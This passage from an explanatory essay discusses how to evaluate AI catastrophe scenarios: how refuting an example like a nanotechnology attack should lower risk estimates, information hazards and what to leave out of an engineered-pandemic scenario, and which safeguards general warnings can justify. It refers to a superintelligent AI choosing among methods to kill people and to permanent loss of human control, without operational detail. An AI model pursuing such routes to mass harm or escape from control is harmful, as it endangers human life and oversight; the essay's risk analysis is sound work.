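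Defenders can point out that Coxon gave up his job, and that Yudkowsky and Soares run a research institute and don't sell AI. Giving up a job is good evidence of sincerity, though a sincere person can still be wrong. Ball's claim about failed predictions is also too broad, since company leaders forecast better than the other groups in Todd's comparison.

A company's motives for warning about a risk don't show whether a particular scenario is sound. If a company exaggerated the risk of a pandemic to attract staff, an outsider could still check how well novices do in the laboratory and whether DNA suppliers screen their orders.

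### When a critic refutes a scenario

Yudkowsky's defenders could answer a physicist's criticism of his nanotechnology story by saying that it was only an example and that a superintelligent AI would find another way. They may be right, but losing the example should still weaken the argument somewhat.

Removing one possible cause of a plant explosion doesn't make the other causes more likely. But an AI that chooses its method might switch to the next-best one, so the effect of ruling out its best method depends on how good the next one is. If the best method has a 60% chance of success and the next has a 55% chance, ruling out the best lowers the AI's chance of success by only five percentage points. If the next has a 5% chance, the drop is 55 points. Anyone who says that the AI would "find another way" is claiming that the alternative is nearly as good, and that claim needs its own argument.

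The reason the scenario failed also matters. If one material turns out to be unsuitable, an AI could use another. But if new machines need long physical experiments, that affects every plan that depends on inventing something quickly, including plans nobody has described yet. The difficulty of reaching isolated communities likewise applies to almost any method of killing everyone.

An author also can't count a scenario as evidence when it looks convincing and then call it irrelevant when it fails. A consistent estimate has to satisfy

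P(catastrophe) = P(*S*) × P(catastrophe if *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(catastrophe if not *S*)

where *S* means that the method in the scenario is feasible. Suppose that someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, thinks *S* is as likely as not, and would raise the estimate to 12% on learning that *S* is true. They must then lower it to 8% on learning that *S* is false. If they wouldn't lower it at all, the scenario was never part of their reason for worrying, and a reader shouldn't treat it as one.

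Refuting a scenario removes its support for the wider claim that AI could cause mass death, and may weaken that claim further if the same barrier blocks other routes. An author who offered the scenario as the best available example also loses some credibility as a judge of what is feasible. The refutation doesn't affect arguments that never relied on the scenario's method, such as the argument that AI systems may develop goals their makers didn't intend. Critics who have refuted one scenario still need to address the other routes before concluding that AI can't cause mass death.

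### Leaving out the dangerous detail

Some writers may withhold a detailed scenario because publishing it could help someone cause the catastrophe it describes. A risk that comes from spreading true information is called an information hazard.

One argument for publishing scenarios is that governments and leading companies have probably thought of most of them already, while hardly any members of the public could carry one out. Public discussion might also lead to preventive laws. The case for publishing is fairly strong for an automated war, which only a state could start, but weaker for a pathogen, because a single capable reader might be enough to carry out the attack. For scenarios like the pathogen, it makes sense to withhold anything that would save an attacker work.

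Critch and Tsimerman published their stories to answer the question "But how?" and for two other reasons. They think large institutions can't take some preventive measures without public support, and they want the danger to become common knowledge. Even if everyone privately finds such scenarios plausible, a person may feel foolish being the first to mention one.

Their stories show that most of a causal pathway can be described publicly. A reader of the story about robotics companies can question whether a company would release a pathogen, or why the bargaining fails, without learning anything about making the weapon.

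Sienicki and Sienicki call their analysis "deliberately non-operational". They describe the conditions for harm, quantities that researchers could measure and questions for defenders, but no procedures. For example, they divide switching off a dangerous system into detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and intervening. A regulator could ask how long each stage would take and who has the authority to act, and the answers would expose weak points without explaining how to attack anything.

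The table applies this approach to an engineered pandemic.

| Subject | What the author can publish | What the author should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | How often novices succeed at a harmless test task with and without AI | Instructions for a dangerous task |
| Screening of DNA orders | Whether the law requires it, and how often it fails in tests | How to get an order past it |
| Spread | Roughly how contagious and deadly the disease would have to be | Which pathogen to use or how to alter it |
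| Public response | How quickly the authorities would have to detect and contain it | How to delay them |

Publishing the information in the middle column still carries some risk. A high failure rate in screening tests might encourage an attacker, but legislators need the same figure to decide whether to require better screening. A developer or regulator can sometimes reduce this risk by fixing a weakness before disclosing it.

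Secrecy also has a drawback, because anyone can claim to know a terrible scenario that is too dangerous to share. The author could show the full version to a few independent experts, who would then report whether its steps are plausible. An information hazard may be a good reason not to name a pathogen, but it rarely prevents an author from saying who would act, roughly how people would die or how many would survive.

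### What a warning can justify

A general warning can justify measures that would help against many dangers. Governments don't need to know how a hostile AI would kill people to fund research on alignment and on detecting deception in AI systems, or to protect employees who report safety problems. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to respond to harms that nobody predicted. They are also turning their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system for when agents reach important levels of capability.

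Designing a particular safeguard takes more than a general warning. DNA screening depends on a scenario in which an attacker has to order DNA, and nobody could design it from the sentence "AI could kill us all". Similarly, a rule that gives officers enough time to question an AI's assessment depends on a scenario in which they approve a nuclear launch too quickly. A test has to measure a particular ability, and a legal duty has to specify what a company must do. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new AI safety laws would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. That objection is fair when a detailed law is based only on a general warning, but much weaker when a law requires DNA screening.

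A company that prepares for only one catastrophe scenario may miss others. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends that developers prepare several scenarios for periods from months to years, as well as for emergencies. It also cautions that the method doesn't specify which driving forces to choose or how to combine them, so the results depend heavily on the participants' knowledge.

Supporters of a pause in AI development don't have to explain how people would die if they can show that continuing would probably lead to a permanent loss of control, which would be a catastrophe even if nobody died at first. But they do have to explain how control would be lost, because otherwise nobody could tell which systems the pause should cover or what evidence would justify ending it.
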